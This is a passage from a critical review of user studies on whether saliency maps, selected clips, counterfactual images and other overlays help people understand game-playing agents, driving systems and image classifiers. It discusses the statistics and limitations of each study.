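Participants described each agent's strategy, picked its most important objects and then chose one agent from each pair. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score over 10,000 recorded decisions.

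### How the important clips were chosen

To choose the important clips, Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an earlier method by Amir and Amir. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the best and second-best actions:

$$I(s) = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

where $a_1$ is the action with the highest Q-value and $a_2$ the one with the next highest. Suppose that Pacman reaches a junction where turning right has a Q-value of 40 and the next best action, which leads towards a ghost, has 15. The importance is 25. In an empty corridor where the two best actions are worth 40 and 39, it is only 1.

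The original method subtracted the lowest Q-value instead of the second highest. That had worked in a simpler version of Pacman with four actions, but the Atari version has nine, several of which often do the same thing. Two of the three agents were biased against certain actions, so they had learned little about what those actions were worth. If one of those actions had an arbitrary Q-value of −60, the empty corridor would get an importance of 100.

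The new formula also has a weakness. If "left" and "up-left" both take Pacman away from a ghost, they may have nearly equal Q-values, which would make the importance close to zero even if turning right would be fatal. Both formulas depend on the agent's Q-value estimates. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous may assign similar Q-values to its options just before it is caught, so the summary could leave out the moment a viewer most needs to see.

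The program ranked the recorded states by importance and chose five for each agent, starting with the most important and skipping any that looked too similar to those already chosen. Each clip showed a chosen state with ten decisions on either side. At four frames per decision and 30 frames per second, a clip lasted just under three seconds, so people judged each agent on about 14 seconds of play.

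### What the clips and the maps added

Huber and colleagues scored the choice of objects with a key they had written in advance. Choosing an object earned a point if it was part of the agent's goal or a main source of information, and otherwise lost half a point or a full point. For the power-pill agent, for instance, Pacman and power pills each earned a point, and every other object lost one. The highest possible total for the three agents was 7.

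| What people saw | Average object score | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw important clips were better at identifying the important objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They were also better at choosing between agents when there were no maps (p = 0.014), but with maps the improvement from 65% to 71% was not significant (p = 0.18). Important clips also made people more satisfied with the videos when describing strategies, whereas the maps made no significant difference to satisfaction.

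Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any score, though two effects were marginal. Among people shown random clips, those who also saw maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062). Among people shown important clips, those who also saw maps wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies, averaging 2.13 compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). If one person were picked at random from each of the two important-clip groups, the one who saw maps would have the better description about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

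The evidence for both effects is weaker than it looks. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement, and also testing for harm would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.12 and 0.18. They also report nine tests of the maps across scores and satisfaction. If the maps had no effect, about one in ten such tests would still give a p-value below 0.1 by chance.

The maps may even have done harm. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps had about half the object score of those without. The reported p-value for an improvement was 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.04. Nobody had predicted a decline, and it did not appear with important clips, so it may be due to chance. Another possible cause is that the glow around Pacman also fell on nearby pellets, which counted against the object score for all three agents. The group whose choices between agents seemed to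 benefit most from the maps was also the worst at identifying what mattered to each agent, which makes it harder to believe that the maps improved their understanding.

It is also unclear how much the higher scores for the written descriptions reflect knowledge of the agent. They came mainly from people noting that the agent focused on the area around Pacman, which the scoring key counted as correct for every agent. The green glow was concentrated there, so people could earn the point by describing where they saw green. This is real information about the agent if the map is faithful. When Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the maps did change, but they depended too little on the fully connected layers, which turn what the network has detected into Q-values.

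The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With important clips, the difference between 70% and 71% correct is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

### Why the maps seemed not to help

People mostly explained their answers by what the agents did. In the groups that saw saliency maps, fewer than one in three justifications mentioned the green highlighting when participants described the agents' strategies, and even fewer did when they chose between agents. One participant wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much."

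Huber and colleagues had expected the maps to matter more than the choice of clips for describing strategies, and found the reverse. They suggest several reasons:

- A moving overlay is hard to follow, and participants had little practice in reading one.
- People had to work out how a highlighted object affects a long-term strategy. In image classification, it may be enough to recognise the object.
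- These maps barely distinguished between actions.
- People who saw important clips may have had less need for the maps, because the clips already showed a lot.

The last reason would explain why the maps appeared to help people choose between agents only when the clips were random. But the written descriptions showed the opposite pattern, and maps may have helped there when the clips were important. Huber and colleagues take this to mean that maps and clips complement each other, with the clips showing an agent's goals and the maps showing what information it uses. People who saw important clips did name the agents' goals more often, but the only evidence that maps add to what those clips show is the marginal result for descriptions.

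A simpler explanation for the difference from the student survey is that students could almost answer its question from the location of the glow. A good *Breakout* player has no use for the hint pixels at the top of the screen. In Pacman, the glow stayed near Pacman for all three agents, and none of the objects it marked was obviously wrong. People had to work out what the agent was doing with those objects, such as fleeing a ghost or hunting it, and the clips showed that more directly than the glow did.

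The experiments also differ in other ways, including the type of map, the length of the videos and whether the same people saw both versions. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need a single experiment that shows people both an agent that relies on an obviously wrong cue and several agents with plausible strategies.

### Altered images that change the agent's action

Later researchers have tried counterfactual images, which are altered frames meant to make the agent choose a different action. For example, Pacman might avoid the shortest route to a power pill. If removing a ghost from the frame would make the agent take that route, the viewer can see that the ghost was the reason, whereas a saliency map could only highlight the ghost.

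*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested such images on 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. The researchers trained one *Space Invaders* agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. As in the student survey, people watched both agents, said which was faulty, saw the explanations and answered again. The explanations covered 20 frames, each shown with a changed version and highlights marking the differences.

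Half of the participants saw changed frames that a neural network had generated. The other half saw real frames, chosen from a recording of 25 million because the agent's network represented them similarly but the agent had acted differently.

| Changed frames | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Real | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

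Both groups had a second try, so being asked twice cannot explain why one group did so much better. A gap of 27 to 14 would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. The group with real frames named the flaw no more often than expected by chance, and often said the frames were confusing. Many of the frames differed from the original in several ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

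The generated frames never moved the faulty agent's ship, so the highlights never marked it. Again, the display happened to suit the planted flaw. People who saw the generated frames most often said they relied mainly on the highlights, which look much like a saliency map. But the highlights marked differences between two images, and no group saw only the highlights or an ordinary saliency map. Everyone also saw a chart of their own earlier answers about what each agent paid attention to, and some said this chart influenced them most.

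The generated frames also mostly failed to explain the agents' individual decisions, even though people had used them to find the right flaw. When *GANterfactual-RL* tested the method on the same two agents, the altered frames led to the intended action only 17% to 18% of the time.

### From planted flaws back to strategies

*GANterfactual-RL* then tested counterfactual images on a task closer to Huber and colleagues' earlier one. It used three Pacman agents, one that pursued power pills, one that pursued blue ghosts and one that tried to survive, and people saw five important frames from each. Some people saw only these frames, some also saw images made with Olson and colleagues' method, and others also saw images made with a new method. The new method's images changed the Pacman agents' actions as intended 46% to 59% of the time.

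People earned a point for each agent whose most important object they identified without adding any wrong ones. The average score was 0.8 without counterfactual images and 1.65 with the new ones (p = 0.001). This is a larger benefit than saliency maps gave in any part of the 2021 experiment. Some of it may come from the researchers' decision to exclude people who never looked at the counterfactual images, a rule that could not apply to the group without them. The researchers kept all 30 people in that group but only 23 of 30 in the group with the new images, and those 23 may have been more diligent.

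Even so, the images did not help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. The researchers suggest that choosing correctly also takes knowledge of the game, since people often assume that surviving longer brings more points. People who saw Olson and colleagues' images were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no explanation, despite giving better answers.

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its result with two earlier studies. It reports that people got 37% of the maximum score for understanding strategies with saliency maps, 50% with the new counterfactual images and 60% with reward bars, which Septon and colleagues had tested. (An average of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55%.) The displays can't be ranked reliably from these figures because the agents, the material people saw and the scoring all differed. Comparing each display with its own control group is more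 informative. Counterfactual images about doubled the score, while adding saliency maps to important clips raised it by 0.05 points.

*RACCER* (2023) used a similar design, including a comparison of two agents, but tested one kind of counterfactual explanation against another. None of these experiments gave some people saliency maps and others counterfactual images of the same agents.

Towers and colleagues compared saliency maps directly with other displays, but they asked people to name one agent's goal rather than choose between agents. Participants named the goal correctly less often with the saliency map than with a chart of expected rewards, yet they rated the map slightly higher for confidence, ease and understanding. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the survey by Zuo and colleagues, in which more than 89% of 63 people said that VisionMask's maps helped them understand game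 agents.

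## Why overlays on moving video are hard to read

Huber and colleagues suspected that motion was one reason their saliency maps helped viewers so little. One participant complained that the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent", and people in pilot studies had said the videos flickered too much. To make an overlay watchable, researchers have to decide which maps to show, how to blend one into the next and how bright to draw them. These choices affect what viewers can learn, and smoothing the overlay may make it less accurate.

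### Several decisions a second

The Pacman videos ran at 30 frames a second, and the agent chose an action every four frames. Viewers therefore saw 7.5 decisions a second, or one every 133 milliseconds, which is shorter than a typical glance. *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise* (Roads, Mozer and Busey, 2016) reanalysed eye-tracking data in which people comparing fingerprints rested their eyes on each spot for about 175 milliseconds. If people watch Pacman at a similar pace, they have time for about 16 glances in a clip of 21 decisions, and some of those will go to the ghosts and the maze rather than the overlay.

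Each decision also has four maps, one for each frame in the agent's input. Only the last of these frames coincides with a decision. During the other three, the agent is still repeating its previous action. Huber and colleagues therefore showed the map for the fourth frame and filled the gaps with blends. For two decisions in a row, the overlay works like this:

| Frame | What the agent does | What the overlay shows |
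|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chooses an action from frames 1 to 4 | The map of frame 4 for that choice |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Repeats the action | A blend of the maps shown at frames 4 and 8 |
| 8 | Chooses again, from frames 5 to 8 | The map of frame 8 for the new choice |

### What smoothing changes

Some of the flicker came from the game. To save computing power, the Atari version of Pacman leaves some objects out of some frames, so they blink when a video shows every frame. Huber and colleagues merged each frame with the one before it, using the brighter value for each pixel. This greatly reduced the blinking, but red pellets sometimes showed through blue ghosts. Merging frames this way would also make a bright object moving across a dark background appear twice, with its previous position as bright as its current one.

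The blended maps reduced a second kind of flicker, which came from the glow jumping between places. But a blend can misrepresent the agent. Suppose one decision depends on a ghost on the left and the next on a power pill on the right. Halfway through the blend, the overlay shows both objects at half strength, as if the agent were weighing one against the other. The blend also starts before the agent makes its next choice, so part of the glow belongs to a decision up to a tenth of a second away. Viewers are unlikely to notice this at normal speed, but three frames in four are blends, so a viewer who pauses at random will usually see a map that mixes two decisions.

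Smoothing can also hide sudden changes. In *Breakout*, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an agent that entered and left its "tunneling mode" within a single frame. This abruptness was a finding because Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. A smoothed overlay would have shown the agent's interest shifting gradually towards the wall.

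### Brightness from one frame to the next

Before drawing a map, researchers usually rescale its values to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{brightness} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where $S$ is the saliency of a pixel or object, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in whatever set of maps they scale together. Suppose that a ghost scores 8 in a frame where the maximum is 10, then 0.8 in the next frame, where the maximum is 1. The minimum is 0 in both. If the researchers scale each frame separately, the ghost has a brightness of 0.8 both times, and the viewer sees no change. If they scale the two frames together, its brightness falls from 0.8 to 0.08, which correctly shows that the ghost now matters a tenth as much.

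Scaling saliency scores separately for each frame or time step is common. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) uses this method for overlays on road scenes, and *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a robot that steers around furniture. With this scaling, some part of the robot's surroundings always gets the maximum score, even if nothing nearby has much effect on its speed.

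Huber and colleagues scaled the four maps of each decision together, separately from the maps of other decisions. LRP divides the chosen action's Q-value among the pixels, so the total relevance is ten times as high for a decision with a Q-value of 50 as for one with a Q-value of 5. After scaling, the maps of the two decisions can look equally bright.

Using one scale for a whole clip, as Anderson and colleagues did for their strategy game, makes the frames comparable, but one extreme moment can leave the rest of the clip almost dark. A meter beside the picture could show each frame's maximum instead, though viewers would then have one more thing to watch.

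### Colours that hide the game

Greydanus and colleagues added each map to one of the screen's three colour channels, with blue for the policy and red for the value estimate. Using two colours lets viewers compare the outputs, but one colour can make the other harder to see. In *Space Invaders*, the researchers noted that a red highlight on one alien made the blue highlight on another "somewhat difficult to see". In three other games, they left out the value map and drew the policy map in green, which stood out better against blue backgrounds.

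Adding colour this way can also change the colour of the objects underneath. A strong green glow turns a pure red object yellow. It has no effect on a pure white or yellow object, whose green channel is already at its maximum, so an important object of that colour may not appear highlighted. In Pacman, a ghost's colour shows whether it is dangerous or edible, and viewers need to know this to make sense of the highlight. Colour also excludes some viewers. Huber and colleagues turned away colour-blind people.

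De Heuvel's team drew a white outline around each object, with thicker outlines for more important ones, which leaves the object's colours visible. *Understanding RL Vision* puts the explanation in separate panels beside the game, one for features that lead the network to predict success and one for features that lead it to predict failure. The panels preserve this distinction, which most overlays omit, but viewers have to look back and forth between them and the game.

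### What the agent remembers

An overlay on the current frame can't show what the agent is using from earlier frames. This is a problem even for Huber's agents, whose input is only four frames. A ghost's earlier positions reveal its direction, but the video leaves out the three maps that show how relevant those positions are to the agent.

The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* can remember much further back. Their recurrent layer keeps a list of 256 numbers that it updates at every step. Greydanus and colleagues tested when this memory mattered by shrinking the numbers by 1% and measuring how much the policy's output changed. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. In *Space Invaders*, they found no clear pattern.

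The researchers call these results preliminary. Just before contact, a small error in the paddle's position can lose the point, so the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1% as well would help settle this. If that effect also peaked just before contact, the memory peak would not be evidence that memory matters more then.

Even a sound version of this test gives only one number for each moment. That number can show that the agent is relying on memory, but not what it remembers. It also doesn't correspond to any position on the screen, so an overlay has nowhere to draw it, and viewers of the *Pong* agent would still see a highlighted paddle and an unmarked ball.

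### How moving highlights affect viewers

Research on learning suggests two reasons why people might struggle with these videos. One is split attention, the extra effort of combining information from different places. To interpret a glow near Pacman, a viewer also has to check where the ghosts are and which way Pacman turns. The other is transient information, which disappears before people have finished processing it. A viewer who wants to compare two maps must remember the first while watching the second. Both ideas fit the complaints about the Pacman videos, but Huber and colleagues did not test either, nor did they compare smoothed with unsmoothed videos, or different speeds, scales or colours. Their only evidence about motion is comments from participants and pilot viewers.

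Experiments on other tasks show that moving highlights can guide people's eyes. Roads and colleagues showed novices pairs of fingerprints while a blinking red spot retraced an expert's gaze. Afterwards the novices' gaze was more like an expert's, even on fingerprints they had not trained on. Following another novice's gaze had no such effect. Replaying an expert's gaze from a different pair of prints had at least part of the effect, so people may have learned roughly where to look rather than which details matter.

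That display was much easier to follow than an agent overlay. The picture was still and showed one spot at a time, which moved on only when the viewer's eyes had reached it. The study also measured where people looked, not whether they matched fingerprints correctly. Roads and colleagues distinguish knowing where to look from knowing what to do with the information there, and a saliency map can help only with the first. Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) similarly say, in *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, that heatmaps of human drivers' gaze are hard to interpret because they don't name the object or explain why a shift in attention matters.

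Highlights may even draw viewers away from the evidence they need. One of Greydanus's weak Pacman agents was not tracking a nearby red ghost, so the ghost stayed unmarked while other parts of the maze were highlighted. The researchers circled the ghost in their published picture to point this out, but people watching a video have no circle to direct them to it.

Motion can't be the only problem, though. Anderson and colleagues stopped their game at every decision, and Towers and colleagues showed maps of single moments. Neither study found that saliency maps improved people's answers about what the agent would do or what its goal was. Specialists can struggle too. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that activation maps, which show where a network responds strongly, had not helped its researchers interpret the actions of an earlier driving model.

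### Overlays on driving video

Several recent user studies have tested overlays on driving video, but most did not use saliency maps. Their overlays mark what the car has detected, not what its next action depends on. For example, a car may detect 20 pedestrians but brake for only one of them.

In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what they call "saliency mapping", though their version paints every detected vehicle and pedestrian in a solid colour. They asked 114 people to imagine that they were remote assistants for automated cars that had stopped in traffic. Different groups saw coloured objects, boxes around the objects, both, or no overlay. Group averages on a five-point questionnaire about understanding and predictability ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. The groups did not differ significantly on this questionnaire,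 in trust, or in self-rated awareness of the situation.

Complacency differed overall (p = 0.042), but no two groups differed significantly. The discussion describes the group with coloured objects as the least complacent, while the results table gives it the highest complacency score, so this finding is best set aside. The study shows that the overlays did not make people feel they understood the car better. It did not test whether they actually understood it better, because participants were not asked to say what the car had missed or what it would do next.

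In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched six eight-minute drives over three days. Neural networks coloured the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in real traffic footage, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the system expected them to cross. Between the first and third days, participants' average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5, and their rating of predictability rose from 3.83 to 4.05. But everyone saw the overlays, so the ratings may have risen because people became more comfortable after several uneventful rides.

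These viewers' comments are more useful for judging readability. Of the 25 who commented, nine complained about clutter, clashing colours or flashing, and one reported headaches. Another wrote that the icon "changed too much on a single pedestrian". The researchers had already removed overlapping detections to reduce flicker. The remaining flicker came partly from the network changing its prediction from frame to frame, so it accurately reflected the system's uncertainty. A steadier icon would have been easier to watch but would have made the system look more certain than it was.

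Other driving studies give a mixed picture, again mostly about trust and awareness:

- *Where the information appears.* Tran, Peillard and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two ways of showing the time until the car would reach an object. Attaching the information to the scene instead of a fixed place on the screen improved trust, perceived safety and how easily people could detect objects. This is what split attention would predict.
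- *What kind of highlight.* In the same paper, boxes and spotlights worked better than other highlights when objects were partly hidden or the scene was ambiguous.
- *How much to show.* *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments. In one, colouring detected objects raised awareness of the situation without changing trust. In another, showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users added to mental load.

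### A robot with its scores on display

De Heuvel and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a robot move among five obstacles. The robot used lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers computed how much a small change in each distance reading would change the robot's forward speed, and used the results to set the thickness of each object's outline. The robot moved for three seconds and stopped, and the outlines stayed visible for one more second. People then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot.

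The researchers compared each ranking with the computed one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them (p < 0.001). Five objects make ten pairs, so if there are no ties, people put an average of about 7.6 pairs in the right order with the outlines and 7.1 without them.

This is a small gain, given that the outlines displayed the answer. The correct ranking came from the same scores that set the outlines' thickness, so the task mainly tested whether people could read the overlay. People got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, even with the robot stopped. Some differences in thickness were too slight to see, and hidden objects could tie at zero. People also did fairly well without the outlines, probably by assuming that objects close to the robot or in its path mattered most. The experiment did not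 test whether people could predict the robot's next move, and the scores left out its steering.

Self-ratings again gave a different impression. People rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot on a seven-point scale, and the average rose from 4.6 with no display to 5.5 with the outlines. It also rose to 5.5 when people saw only the robot's laser beams, although the beams did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display significantly changed trust.

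### Pausing, slowing down and stacking

Pausing gives viewers time to look, but they may not use it. Huber's participants could pause the videos, and the researchers concluded that this was not enough. Apart from a slight effect in one group without maps, they found no notable differences between the groups in viewing time or number of pauses. Stopping the video automatically at each decision would be more reliable and would ensure viewers see an actual map rather than a blend. De Heuvel's experiment gives this approach some support, but it had no version in which the robot kept moving.

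Selecting clips reduces the amount of video people have to watch. In the Pacman experiment, the choice of clips helped more than the saliency maps did. But the selected clips still showed 7.5 decisions a second, so selection doesn't make each map easier to read.

Slower playback would address the speed directly, but none of these studies compared playback speeds. The Pacman videos already ran at half the game's speed, because they showed every frame at 30 frames a second and the Atari console draws 60. To give each decision a full second, they would have to run 7.5 times slower still. A three-second clip would then last 21 seconds, and five clips for each of three agents would take just over five minutes. That is manageable for a short summary, but whole games would take too long. Slow playback also can't help a passenger in a moving car, who has to follow the overlay in real time.

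Another option is to remove the motion. Douglas, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Towers of Saliency*, built a virtual-reality display for an agent that plays Pommerman, a game of bombs on an eight-by-eight board. At each step, they changed one tile at a time and recorded how much the probability of each action changed. The display shows each step as a flat layer with a block for each tile, and a wider block means a larger change. For each of the six actions, the layers stack into a separate tower about two metres tall.

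A tower shows a whole game at once, so nothing flickers or disappears. It also avoids the brightness problem, because changes in probability can be compared between steps without rescaling. But Douglas and colleagues discarded the sign of each change, so a wide block may mean that a tile encouraged or discouraged the action. The board at the bottom shows only one selected step, so viewers have to match a layer near the top with a board at floor level. A game of 200 steps would fill the six towers with 76,800 blocks, each about a centimetre high. The researchers did not test whether people understood the agent better with the towers.

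A simpler static display would be a line chart of each object's total relevance over time, using totals like those Beylier and colleagues calculated. It would fit on an ordinary screen and show when a *Breakout* agent shifts from the ball to the bricks, but not where the objects were. Viewers would still need the video to make sense of the shift.

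## What user studies of image classifiers found

Researchers have run far more user studies with still images, which avoid the problem of motion, than with video of agents. In *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), Romy Müller reviewed 68 of these still-image studies. Saliency maps helped people with some tasks, but often made no difference and sometimes made performance worse. The task usually mattered more than the type of map.

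### How Müller chose and counted the studies

Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations in both directions. The 68 studies came from 52 publications, most of which appeared after 2020. Each study had to assess how saliency maps affected people's performance, so opinions about the maps did not count. Müller also left out studies that used simulated maps and studies that paired the maps with AI advice the comparison group did not get. At least 42 of the 68 studies used laypeople, and few compared people with different levels of expertise.

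Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These numbers add up to more than 47 because some studies reported different results for different conditions or measures. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and a study in which maps helped in one of six conditions is counted as finding a benefit, just like one in which they helped in every condition.

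The quality of the studies also varied. Müller set no minimum standard for including them, and only 36 of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of how people performed. The review is therefore better evidence of when maps tend to help than of how much they help.

### Questions about the AI and questions about the image

Müller's main distinction is between tasks that focus on the AI and tasks that focus on the image. In the first kind, a person might look at a photo of a horse behind a fence and predict whether a classifier will recognise the horse. In the second, a radiologist might use a scan, an AI's diagnosis and a saliency map to decide whether there is a tumour. The radiologist wants to get the diagnosis right and may not care how the AI reached its own.

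Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI, but they depended on what people had to work out:

| Focus | What people had to do | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Notice that a classifier relies on the wrong thing | Helped, with some exceptions |
| AI | Learn how a classifier correctly tells similar leaves apart | Helped |
| AI | Learn why a classifier confuses two similar animals | Did not help |
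| Image | Name everyday objects | Did not help |
| Image | Classify medical or sonar images | Usually did not help |
| Image | Learn to recognise new categories, with maps as feedback | Helped |

Müller attributes these results to whether a task depends on knowing where to look. A map can show a beginner which part of a bird distinguishes it from a similar species. But someone guessing a stranger's age already knows to look at the face, and highlighting the area around the eyes does not help them estimate age from the wrinkles there.

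This explanation is plausible, but Müller had to infer what each task required from the description of the experiment, and it is easier to decide that a task depended on location after seeing that maps helped with it. Some tasks that seem well suited to maps also had poor results. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested 50 people on networks that relied to different degrees on a picture or on a caption written across it. People who saw saliency maps correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

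### Why it matters whether the AI is right

Saliency maps helped people with tasks about the AI mostly when the AI was wrong, and with tasks about the image mostly when the AI was right.

The first half of this pattern makes sense because people tend to expect a classifier to recognise whatever they find easy to recognise themselves. Suppose a classifier labels 80 out of 100 photos correctly, and someone predicts it will get all 100 right. Their predictions are already correct for the 80 photos, so a strange-looking map can only create unnecessary doubt about those. A map can improve only their predictions for the other 20, perhaps by showing that the classifier is responding to the grass instead of the horse.

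When the question is about the image, the person uses the AI as an adviser. If the AI is right, its saliency map may highlight a tumour that a radiologist missed, but if the AI is wrong, the map may highlight healthy tissue and make a false diagnosis more convincing. Müller cites a study by Sayres and colleagues in which doctors checked eye images for damage caused by diabetes. The maps made the doctors more accurate when there was damage, but also led them to diagnose it in some healthy eyes.

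This pattern is not much help in deciding when to show a saliency map, because viewers do not know in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong. The overall benefit of the maps depends on how often the AI makes mistakes.

### Predicting whether a network will find a cat

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photos and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Nobody saw a map of the photo they were asked about, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that applied to new photos.

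People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and the true gain could be from almost nothing to about 11 percentage points. Seeing the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how accurate each group was for each kind of photo:

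| What the network did | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal (6 photos) | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal (4 photos) | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an animal that was not there (4 photos) | 45% | 49% |

Almost the entire gain came from photos that the network got wrong, as Müller's pattern would suggest. The maps did not simply make people more sceptical, because scepticism would have lowered their accuracy in the first row. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about the different kinds of photo because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photos in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

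Even with maps, people did slightly worse than a coin toss on the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on 43% of the photos. This high share of mistakes probably made the maps look more useful than they would be in practice. If a classifier were right 90% of the time, and the gains on its right answers and on its wrong answers each stayed the same, the overall gain would fall from 5.6 percentage points to about 1.4.

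Participants also listed the features they thought the network relied on. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 84% of those listed by people who saw maps and 55% of those listed by people who did not. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map cannot mark brightness or contrast, because these are properties of the whole picture. If poor lighting caused a mistake, a map might draw attention away from the cause.

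### Knowing where without knowing what

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six types of map in three experiments, each with about 240 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photos. Most groups saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. Participants could look back at the examples instead of relying on memory.

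Each experiment used a different pair of categories. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another correctly distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and the researchers chose photos so that half of its answers were wrong. These are the average percentages of correct predictions over the three tests:

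| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Plain gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Map of eye-catching features | 59% | 77% | 56% |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves, while SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps did so for leaves. No map significantly improved predictions for foxes. The maps in the last row highlighted eye-catching features of the picture, without using the classifier. They did not produce similar gains, so the real maps' benefits did not come only from giving people something extra to look at.

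Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with foxes because they show where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. Highlighted snow suggests that the classifier is using the background. A highlighted ear is less informative, because both species have ears and the map doesn't show whether the ear's width, shape or colour matters. To test this idea, they used a computer measure of how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two categories. The maps tended to be less useful when the areas looked more similar.

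This result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the experiments used only three pairs of categories, and the pairs also differed in other ways. The fox classifier's mistakes may have followed no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. If so, even a perfect description of what it detected in each ear might not have helped.

The fox experiment also suggests that maps help people with only some of the AI's mistakes. Müller concludes that maps can reveal mistakes caused by relying on the background or another wrong part of the picture, but are much less useful when two categories look alike. Studies that combined a map with information about what the classifier had detected, such as similar training pictures, consistently found the combination more helpful than the map alone.

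### Maps that make wrong answers look right

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 tests with 50 people each, using Grad-CAM and three other types of explanation. In one test, people saw a photo of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted species. They judged 72% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67% of the incorrect ones, so the maps gave them little help in telling the two apart.

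In another test, people saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and had to pick the one for the correct species. They succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier's top prediction was right, but 26% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing. The maps therefore contained some information about the classifier's preferred answer, but people could not use them to correct its mistakes.

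Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of agreement to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But they compared people's answers with guessing, not with the answers of a group without maps, so their experiments can't be used to determine how much the maps contributed. People may have accepted most predictions simply because they came from an AI. Other studies in Müller's review did compare people with and without maps, and some found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

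### Three ways to choose the best map

Developers can judge a map by asking people whether they like it, testing what it helps them do, or calculating a score without involving people. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used all three methods to compare Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw only one type of map.

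For each of 12 categories, participants looked at three photos with maps and estimated how often the classifier recognised that category correctly. They then judged which of six more photos it would get right. The three methods of evaluation gave different answers:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
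| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on a mathematical measure | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

People estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or guided backpropagation. They also predicted its results for single photos significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME. But satisfaction and trust were about the same for all three maps. Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with a randomised network, although it most often had the best mathematical scores.

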